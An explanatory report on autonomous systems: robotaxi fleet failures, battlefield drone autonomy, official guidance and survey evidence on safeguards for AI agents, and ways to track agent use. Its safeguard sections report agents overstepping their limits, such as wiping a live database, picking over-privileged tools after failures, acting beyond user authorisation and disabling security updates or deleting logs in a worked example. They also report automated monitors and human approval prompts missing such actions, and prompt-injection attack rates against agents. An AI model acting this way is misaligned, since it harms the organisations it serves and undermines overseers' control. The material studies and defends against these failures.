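In August 2023, California allowed Cruise, owned by General Motors, to run a commercial driverless service around the clock. Two months later, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state took away Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before it showed the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the company.

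Waymo, a sister company of Google, kept its permits and expanded. Its cars don't need a driver within a set area, which is Level 4 on SAE's scale. Quartz reported Waymo's 2024 figures, and the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) lists the later ones.

| Date | Waymo's paid rides per week | Average monthly growth since previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 26% |
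| April 2025 | 250,000 | 12% |
| Early February 2026 | More than 400,000 | 5% |
| Late March 2026 | 500,000 | 15% |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" | Unknown |

The jump in early 2026 may be partly due to rounding, since "more than 400,000" could have meant 440,000. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, left the weekly figure out of its earnings calls in July and October.

Waymo's service has probably kept growing since March. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) put the fleet at about 3,000 cars that month, and Waymo's recall filings in November covered 4,488. The number of cities it serves rose from 11 in April to 15 in late October. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo now provides 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week, based partly on the growth in its weekly driverless miles, which rose by about half between the second quarter and late November.

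However, the number of miles driven is a poor guide to the number of rides. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the data that Waymo must give the state regulator. In the third quarter, Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the second but provided 3% fewer rides. Almost half of those miles had no passenger on board.

A rough check that doesn't use miles gives a similar estimate. Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each city, which put a little under 60% of the cars in California. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was around 600,000 rides a week, far short of the million Waymo had aimed to reach by the end of 2026.

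Weekly rides in California also dipped for a few months. They peaked at about 330,000 in April, fell to 315,000 in June and averaged 288,000 in July and August, before reaching September's record. In May, Waymo stopped using freeways in several cities because of how its cars handled construction zones, according to SFist (2026). It began returning to freeways at the end of July. The timing suggests that the pause caused much of the dip, though the data don't show why people took fewer rides.

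Another dip may follow, because on 11 November California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

In China, Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). Waymo drove about 54 million in California alone. Apollo Go's total distance had passed 240 million kilometres by October 2025, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, and 390 million a year later, an average of roughly 37 million per quarter. The third-quarter distance was below that average, so the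 service may have stopped growing. *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension* (Miller, 2026) reports that China stopped issuing new permits in April, which would help explain the lack of growth.

### How a fleet can fail

A driverless car acts on what its cameras, radar and lasers detect, so an attacker can change its behaviour by changing the scene around it. In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent put a few small stickers on a road surface and made a Tesla's driver-assistance system steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2023, activists stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Both methods work without access to the car's software, but an attacker would have to repeat them in many places to affect a whole fleet.

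Remote access could let an attacker affect many vehicles at once. In 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep through its mobile connection, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Driverless taxis depend on such connections much more, because remote staff help when a car's software cannot handle a situation. Some of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines. US Senator Edward Markey warned that hostile actors could take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026).

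Markey probably overstates what an intruder could do at Waymo, where remote staff give the cars guidance. But false guidance, or none, could still leave hundreds of cars blocking the streets. Some safety rules also create new targets. California requires companies to give a remote operator the power to immobilise a car, and lets emergency officials send a fleet instructions to avoid an area. An intruder who gained these powers could use them to block streets, which the rules are meant to prevent.

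A single fault can have the same effect without an attacker. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, China, according to the Associated Press. One passenger saw a message that help would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*).

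Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered the cars' safety stops. Such a stop is usually sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it is much more dangerous on an expressway or when a hundred cars stop together. Testing one car would not reveal the danger of many stopping at once, as with trading agents that all sell at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented fleet failure began on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But as a precaution dating from the company's early days, the software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

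At first, most cars got through. The Voice of San Francisco reports that as the blackout continued into the evening, requests for confirmation increased and overloaded the remote staff. Cars waited in the road for answers, and more than 1,500 of them stalled for at least two minutes.

The queue of requests could grow quickly because Waymo had few people to answer them. KQED reported in March that 70 remote operators handled requests from the whole national fleet. If 1,500 cars had sent a request at the same moment, each operator would have had about 21 to answer. At one minute each, the last car would have waited more than 20 minutes. The real requests were spread over several hours, but stalled cars also made traffic worse for other cars. Some robotaxis blocked others, according to Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order.

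The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. An emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

Waymo stressed in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days later, that its cars had that day crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out. That may be true of the individual cars, but it is weak evidence that the fleet could cope, because a fleet with an excellent crash record can still block traffic across a city for an evening.

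#### What changed afterwards

After a software update, Waymo can tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, and cars that meet dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a company manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and began sorting problems by urgency. It would not say how many extra people it had hired.

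The update removed a human approval step that had itself become dangerous. This should prevent the same queue, but no person will catch a car's misjudgement at a junction where the traffic lights are out. The update also depends on Waymo being able to reach its cars. The blackout disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of cars stuck in the road.

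Waymo's cars still need a lot of help on ordinary days. In California, they stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 times a day. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so a larger fleet will need more staff unless the software improves.

The rules changed too. A state law gave companies until July 2026 to provide a hotline on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. Since April, companies have also had to report when a car gets stuck in a traffic lane, for how long, and whether others stopped at the same time. Officials had previously learned of many such cases from social media and the news. The same rules let the state limit where, when and how many cars operate. Before, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. November's freeway ban, for example, kept Waymo off the roads where its cars had failed but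 let them continue elsewhere.

### What weapons do by themselves

Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). A person steers many of these drones by watching video from an on-board camera, so the figure doesn't measure autonomy. Software may control some parts of an attack while the pilot controls the rest.

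In June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. People launched the strike, while software handled navigation and timing and kept more than 100 drones out of each other's way, according to two defence executives whose article ExecutiveBiz summarises in *Defense Executives Call for Unified Autonomy Standards*. In a March 2025 report, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that Ukrainian drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for manually controlled ones. She also found that fully autonomous weapons were not yet in use on the battlefield.

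That had changed only slightly by late 2026. Activists say armed drones have chosen and struck targets on their own in a few cases, but such use has not been widespread, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

| Function | What the software does | Evidence of use in war |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Follows a route without a pilot steering | Strong, including Operation Spiderweb |
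| Target recognition | Picks out likely vehicles or people in the camera's view | Good, usually with a person checking |
| Final approach | Keeps flying at a target that a person has chosen | Good, especially where jamming is heavy |
| Choice of target | Finds and attacks something that no person has chosen | A few reported cases |

Manufacturers have reasons to blur these distinctions. The two executives complain that the industry uses "autonomy" for anything from an advanced autopilot to a system that makes its own decisions. They work for companies that sell such systems, so their criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the industry.

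Combat videos rarely show whether a weapon chose its own target. A clip of a drone hitting a tank looks much the same whether a pilot steered the drone all the way, a pilot selected the tank and software finished the approach, or software found the tank unaided. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the drone's settings and a record of what the operator saw and ordered. Without that evidence, a claim that the weapon chose its own target is unproven, much like an advertising claim.

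### Jamming, mistakes and deception

A remotely piloted drone needs one radio link to send video to its pilot and another to receive commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. It works best close to the target, where the drone is nearest the jammer and farthest from its pilot, so the links often fail in the last few hundred metres. Software that can finish the approach without the pilot makes the jammer much less useful.

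A former Pentagon official, writing in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), cites this kind of disruption in Ukraine as a reason militaries need AI-enabled weapons. Another solution, used by both sides in Ukraine, is to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable that trails behind it, which a radio jammer cannot block. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot stays in control.

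A remote pilot uses the same radio link to order an attack and to call it off. If the link fails and a bus then pulls up beside the target, the pilot can't stop the strike, even if a person chose the target.

Letting software choose the target is riskier, and the risk depends heavily on where a military uses it. Suppose a program correctly recognises 95% of military vehicles but mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a road with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, it would select 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones. Near a front line with 900 military and 100 civilian vehicles, it would select 855 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy in both places, even though most of the vehicles selected on the road would be civilian.

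An enemy can also make mistakes more likely. Armies have long used inflatable or wooden decoys to make opponents waste ammunition, and if no person looks at the picture, a decoy only has to fool the software. A more ruthless enemy could place something that resembles a weapon next to a school and publicise the resulting attack.

A person's approval does not always prevent such errors, because software that is usually right can be hard to overrule in a hurry. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and its operators, who had little time to decide, accepted the classification.

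### The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the armed forces. An effort called Project Agincourt is supposed to establish a path to the command by 1 October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its leader, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with narrower purchasing powers.

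The US Army is setting up a command for unmanned and autonomous warfare and wants autonomous artillery and missile systems, combat vehicles and reconnaissance equipment in service by the 2028 financial year, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

These plans aim to speed up the purchase and use of autonomous systems, but they don't cover when a weapon may choose its own target. The Pentagon directive that covers this prohibits no type of weapon and, according to the former official, doesn't require a human in the loop. It does require senior leaders to conduct two extra reviews of some autonomous weapons, one before development and one before use. The White House had already ordered a review of the directive in mid-2026, so the armed forces are planning large purchases of autonomous systems while the rules for using them are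 unsettled.

### Should there be binding international rules?

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after more than a decade of talks. A group of government experts has two years to develop a text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The talks took place under a UN convention on conventional weapons whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

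About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine relies on drones, yet it was among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

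Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons argue that machines that select targets from sensor data could kill unlawfully and leave nobody clearly responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, adds that governments should act before armies come to depend on these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

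Opponents can argue that existing law already prohibits attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, and that requiring a constant radio link would give an advantage to whoever had the best jammers. The jamming argument is a good objection to a ban on all autonomy, but it is much weaker against the Red Cross proposal, which could still allow a drone to finish its approach to a tank that a person had chosen.

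Verification is a harder problem, because a software update could turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't, and an inspector would see no difference from the outside. A country that followed the rules might then face an enemy that only pretended to. Binding rules can still work without inspections. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 with no inspection system, and armies have largely complied, but they had far less to gain from those lasers than they have from drones.

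Supporters could also take the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. In October, 163 states backed a resolution there calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty made that way could go ahead without the United States or Russia, but it would bind them only if they joined.

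## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and how widely are they used?

Security teams have long used narrow permissions, separate accounts, logs and off switches to control staff and ordinary software. The same safeguards can limit the harm an agent does, whether an attacker has hijacked it or it has overstepped by itself. Most large companies seem to have only partly applied them to their agents.

### The Five Eyes guidance

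The main official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 1 May 2026 with its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. It sorts the risks into five categories. The examples below involve an agent that installs software updates on a company's 400 computers.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example with the update agent |
|---|---|---|
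| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | It can change any file on any computer |
| Design and configuration | The set-up is insecure from the start | The system checks its permissions once, at start-up, and never again |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | Told to keep computers running, it turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
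| Structure | Connected agents and tools pass on each other's errors | It trusts another agent's false report that an update passed its tests |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents chose, tested and installed a bad update, and the logs don't show which one erred |

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is hard to reconcile with their statement at the start of the same document that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and "support mission-critical capabilities".

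The two statements don't strictly conflict, because one describes what organisations do and the other what they should do. A power company could also follow the advice by using an agent only for low-risk work, such as booking meeting rooms. But many of the recommended controls make sense only for riskier work. For example, the agencies suggest temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and approval by both a person and several agents for high-stakes ones. In effect, the guidance advises caution but also lists precautions for organisations that take on riskier work anyway.

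The agencies advise classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they set no threshold for low risk. By these criteria, updating one office laptop is probably low-risk, but updating all 400 computers at once is not, because a faulty update could stop the whole company from working.

### Limiting and checking access

Under least privilege, the update agent could download software only from approved suppliers and write only to the folders where programs are stored. In the agencies' example, these limits would have stopped it from deleting the firewall logs.

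Least privilege can't make this agent harmless, though, because the updates it installs are code that the computer will run, often with extensive rights. If an attacker tampers with a supplier's update, even an agent with the narrowest workable permissions may install it.

The limits also need to be enforced outside the model. In the *ToolPrivBench* test, described in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models often chose a more powerful tool than the job needed, especially after a temporary failure. When the update agent's usual installer times out, the agent might switch to an administrator's tool if it has one.

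An agent with a separate identity has its own account and keys. This makes a stolen key easier to cancel and lets the company see which changes the agent made. If the agent uses an engineer's account instead, the log will list the agent's changes under the engineer's name.

Agents commonly borrow people's identities. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that 53% of engineers log agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens, according to Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026). In a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, 36% said their organisation gave agents dedicated identities, 43% said it used shared accounts and 31% said it let agents use a person's identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Organisations often used more than one approach.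 Aembit, which sells identity management for software and agents, commissioned the survey, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*.

The agencies also recommend checking an agent's authority at every request. Suppose the update agent may change the payroll server only on Sunday nights. If the system checks this only when the agent starts, a job that overruns could restart the server on Monday morning while staff are running the payroll. A check before each action would block the restart. It could also establish whether the person who made the request was authorized to make it. But the check only applies rules that someone has written, so it can't confirm that a permitted update will work.

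### Human approval and approval fatigue

The agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. This safeguard fails when people see so many requests that they stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands at permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

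Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were also not risking their own computers, and people who are might be more careful. Still, reports from real users suggest a similar problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains.

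People did much better in an experiment with 113 participants from outside the software industry, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. But the prompts were in plain language, the session was short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Someone supervising the update agent might see one bad update among several hundred good ones, which is closer to Anthropic's test.

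Yan also tested two ways of asking people for approval less often. In one group, participants set rules in advance but blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They had mostly chosen "ask me" as the rule, then approved the action when asked. In the other group, a model reviewed each action first and referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. A filter that flags every bad action may therefore not help much if people approve the actions it flags.

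Asking for approval less often may still help over a longer period. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues, from modelling rather than tests on people, that a reviewer who sees five requests can catch an attack that a reviewer on their three-hundredth would approve. The company could let the update agent try each update on ten computers, then ask once before installing it on the other 390. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and that tools don't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

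Automated review can also miss unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorised. In the cases it missed, the check usually identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

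### Undoing, recording and stopping

A company can save a copy of each computer before an update, so staff can restore the copy if the update fails. But doing so brings back the flaw the update was meant to fix, and it can't recover data that leaked in the meantime. The copies need to be stored where the agent cannot delete them.

Logs need the same protection. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to their logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Good logs help investigators find the cause of a failure and can trigger an alarm, but they don't prevent failures by themselves. Logs are also often incomplete. Palo Alto Networks found that 40% of organisations had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions.

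A company can stop an agent by cancelling its credentials or shutting down the computer it runs on. In the survey for Aembit, 49% of organisations used the first method and 42% the second. Either method could leave some computers unable to start if it interrupted the update agent halfway through an installation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares an escalator, which anyone can stop with one button, with a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in the right order. An agent can be harder to stop than either, because it may have passed work to other agents that carry on without it.

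Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Many of these incidents did not involve agents, so this figure is a poor guide to how often people stop agents. When an agent could have been stopped but wasn't, people mostly lacked the technical means rather than the legal authority.

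### Do access limits reduce harm?

The best evidence comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, each with a matching version that left out the suspected cause. In the rebuild of the Replit database deletion, current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs when the software tests were connected to the live database, and in none when the tests used a temporary one. Across all the rebuilds, five models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the suspected cause was absent.

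Excessive access didn't cause every incident, but the results support the researchers' advice to keep credentials for live systems out of an agent's reach. This matters even for a company that doesn't expect an attack, since 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm had no attacker. When a rule was repeated to the agent, most of the harm still occurred. A warning that named the specific danger worked much better, but someone has to know about the danger to write it.

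Access limits also appear to work against prompt injection. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, had a model list the tools each task should need before the agent read any outside text, then checked every action against the list. One version cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.7% to 4.3%, assuming the system also holds back actions it only flags as suspicious. It blocked something outright in 8.8% of legitimate tasks, and blocked or flagged something in 27.6%. Shavit, who works for the security company Silverfort, used recorded runs of a 2024 model. In a small live trial with a current agent, no attacks succeeded even without the limits, so the trial couldn't show whether the limits helped.

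An agent's permissions can be limited more tightly if the limits change with each task. An update agent's role might require access to all 400 computers over a year, but tonight's task might involve only one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) estimated that role-based limits removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure from unnecessary permissions, and that adding limits for each task raised this to 84.4%. But about 21% of tasks lost a permission they needed, more than twice the maximum Noyan had set for practical use. Noyan also counted those wrongly removed permissions as a gain in the 84.4% figure. The data were synthetic, and the study measured exposure rather than harm.

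Evidence from real companies is weaker. Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, interviewed 205 security and platform leaders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, organisations that gave AI systems too much access had a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those that enforced least privilege. Access may explain part of the difference, but companies that enforce least privilege are probably more careful in other ways and may use fewer agents.

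A better study would introduce access limits in some departments before others, compare the results, and count the legitimate work that the limits blocked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging least-privilege systems, and argues for measuring false refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

### What companies do in practice

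Two surveys from 2026 allow a rough comparison between the agencies' advice and what companies do. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) conducted for Cequence Security, a seller of protection for applications and agents. According to Cequence, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers from Illumio, which sells software that restricts connections between systems.

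| Safeguard | Agencies' advice | Organisations that do it | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Give only the access the task requires | 32.7% | EMA, for Cequence |
| Separate identity | Give every agent its own identity and keys | 54.5% require and enforce it | EMA, for Cequence |
| Authority checks | Check every request as it happens | 34.2% | EMA, for Cequence |
| Logging | Keep comprehensive records of agents' actions | 49% can see and audit every action | Illumio |
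| Stopping | Restrict an agent automatically when it misbehaves | 32.2% can detect and contain it within minutes | EMA, for Cequence |

Respondents were much more confident than these figures would justify. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. In Illumio's, 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed their data, but only 49% could audit every action. Both sponsors benefit if companies worry about this gap, and neither survey provides much information about small firms. But the sponsors sell different products, and their surveys had similar findings.

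Human approval is common but seems to be declining. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% of organisations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and have people review riskier actions. When an agent exceeded its permitted scope, 38% required human approval and only 11% blocked the action automatically. In Illumio's survey, 70% of respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

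Most of Illumio's respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named explicit permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, says companies struggle to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a useful workflow. He says they plan to tighten the agent's access once they understand it better, but rarely do.

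### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

The main objection to strict limits is that they remove much of the benefit of agents, which companies use to avoid specifying and approving every step. Noyan's limits interfered with a fifth of tasks. Waiting for approval also creates a security risk for the update agent, because attackers can exploit a published flaw until the company installs the fix.

Slow approval can also lead people to bypass the rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells computing services for running agents, interviewed 154 executives. Some of their organisations took a month to approve a two-week experiment, and some teams stopped asking for approval (Markovic, 2026, *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*). An unapproved agent will probably have fewer limits than one that went through a slow review.

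AWS, like the agencies, recommends gradually giving an agent more autonomy and setting its security limits outside the agent. The update agent could spend its first month only recommending updates, then install them on laptops, and later on servers. Many managers seem to want both speed and control. In a survey of 3,600 people by the research firm Vanson Bourne, 87% wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted more effective controls, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026).

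The objection is strong against requiring a person to approve every update, which is slow and may catch few problems. It is much weaker against blocking actions the update agent never needs to take, such as deleting firewall logs or reading payroll files, because blocking them hardly disrupts the company's work.

### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act contains the most relevant binding rules, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. It will require these systems to keep logs and allow human oversight, including a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. The people overseeing a system must also be able to recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, a problem closely related to approval fatigue.

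An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not its autonomy. An agent that updates office laptops would probably not be high-risk, but one at a waterworks might be if it served as a safety component.

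Older laws apply in the meantime. A company has the same data-protection duties when its agent leaks customer records as when an employee does. Nandakumara adds that financial regulators in Britain and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does.

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI systems, according to Perez, and state laws mostly require reporting, assessment or disclosure. In June 2026, the federal government instead used export-control rules to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and general access returned around the end of the month. A company whose update agent ran on one of these models would have needed a replacement immediately.

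*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals from members of Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The proposals mainly concern companies that build advanced models, so they would probably do little about a business that gives an ordinary agent too much access.

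Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system, and none fully explained who should coordinate the stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could restart. Restart rules would matter a great deal for the update agent, because the company's computers would go without security fixes while it was off.

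## How can adoption and incidents be tracked over time?

Without repeated measurements of how much agents do and how often they fail, it is hard to tell whether safeguards are working. Researchers can take these measurements in several ways, but each misses some users, and changes in the methods or the agents can make old and new figures hard to compare.

### Seven ways to measure use

| Instrument | What it counts | Possible updates | Who is missing | What would break the series |
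|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official surveys | Firms that report using AI or agents | Every two weeks in the US, yearly in many countries | Government bodies, and staff who use agents without telling anyone | New wording, or a shift in what people call an agent |
| Tool registries | Published tools and their downloads | Monthly | Users of private tools and ready-made connectors | Agents using general-purpose tools or building their own |
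| Provider telemetry | Actions, sessions and approvals on one company's products | Daily | Users of other companies' models or of downloaded ones | New default settings, or a company that stops publishing |
| Product indexes | Features and documented safeguards of agents on sale | Yearly so far | Small, specialised and in-house agents | New entry rules |
| Traces in public code | Projects in which agents left recognisable marks | Daily | Private projects, and agents that leave no marks | Agents changing or hiding their marks |
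| Web traffic | Requests that websites can attribute to agents | Continuous | Agents that look like a person's browser | Agents starting or ceasing to identify themselves |
| Decoy systems | Suspected agents that attack a fake target | Continuous | Harmless agents, and attackers who avoid decoys | Agents getting better at resisting the test that exposes them |

Official surveys are the best guide to AI adoption among ordinary firms, because statistics offices choose whom to ask instead of relying on volunteers or customers. But the results depend on how the questions are worded. When the US Census Bureau broadened its question about AI, the reported rate of AI use among large firms more than doubled within months. A statistics office can measure the effect of a wording change by asking half its sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds. This helps keep its figures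 comparable over time.

Tool registries give earlier warning. Stein notes that an unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its Claude app and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. But on one of the two download sites Stein used, 13 tool servers accounted for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying even one could noticeably change the trend.

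Registries are also likely to become less informative. A tool that issues refunds shows what an agent is for, but a browser tool could be used to issue a refund, book a flight or file a tax return. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. If that continues, Stein expects tool counts to reveal less about which sectors are using agents. The method will stop being useful if agents build their own tools as they need them. Coding agents already help make tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, although people still published them. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", written workflows that agents follow to do a particular job with general tools.

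Provider telemetry is the most detailed source on what agents do, but the figures can change when a provider changes its product. When Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an automated check as the default in August 2026, the share of actions that people approved probably fell, even if users trusted the agent no more than before. Security companies also collect telemetry. Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) found infrastructure for the Model Context Protocol in 21.6% of customer systems in August 2026, up from 16.7% in January. Those customers buy software to protect connections between programs, so they probably use agents more than most firms do.

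The totals in the first two editions of the AI Agent Index are not comparable. The 2024 edition covered 67 systems and the 2025 edition only 30, because the researchers tightened the entry rules and studied each product in more depth. The drop doesn't mean that there were fewer agents. The share of missing information would be a better measure to repeat. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 227 of 1,350 entries, and researchers could calculate the same share for a later edition if they kept the same questions.

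### Traces in public code

Coding agents leave traces in projects that older autocomplete tools did not. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists dozens of them, such as an instruction file called CLAUDE.md or a saved change that credits an agent as co-author.

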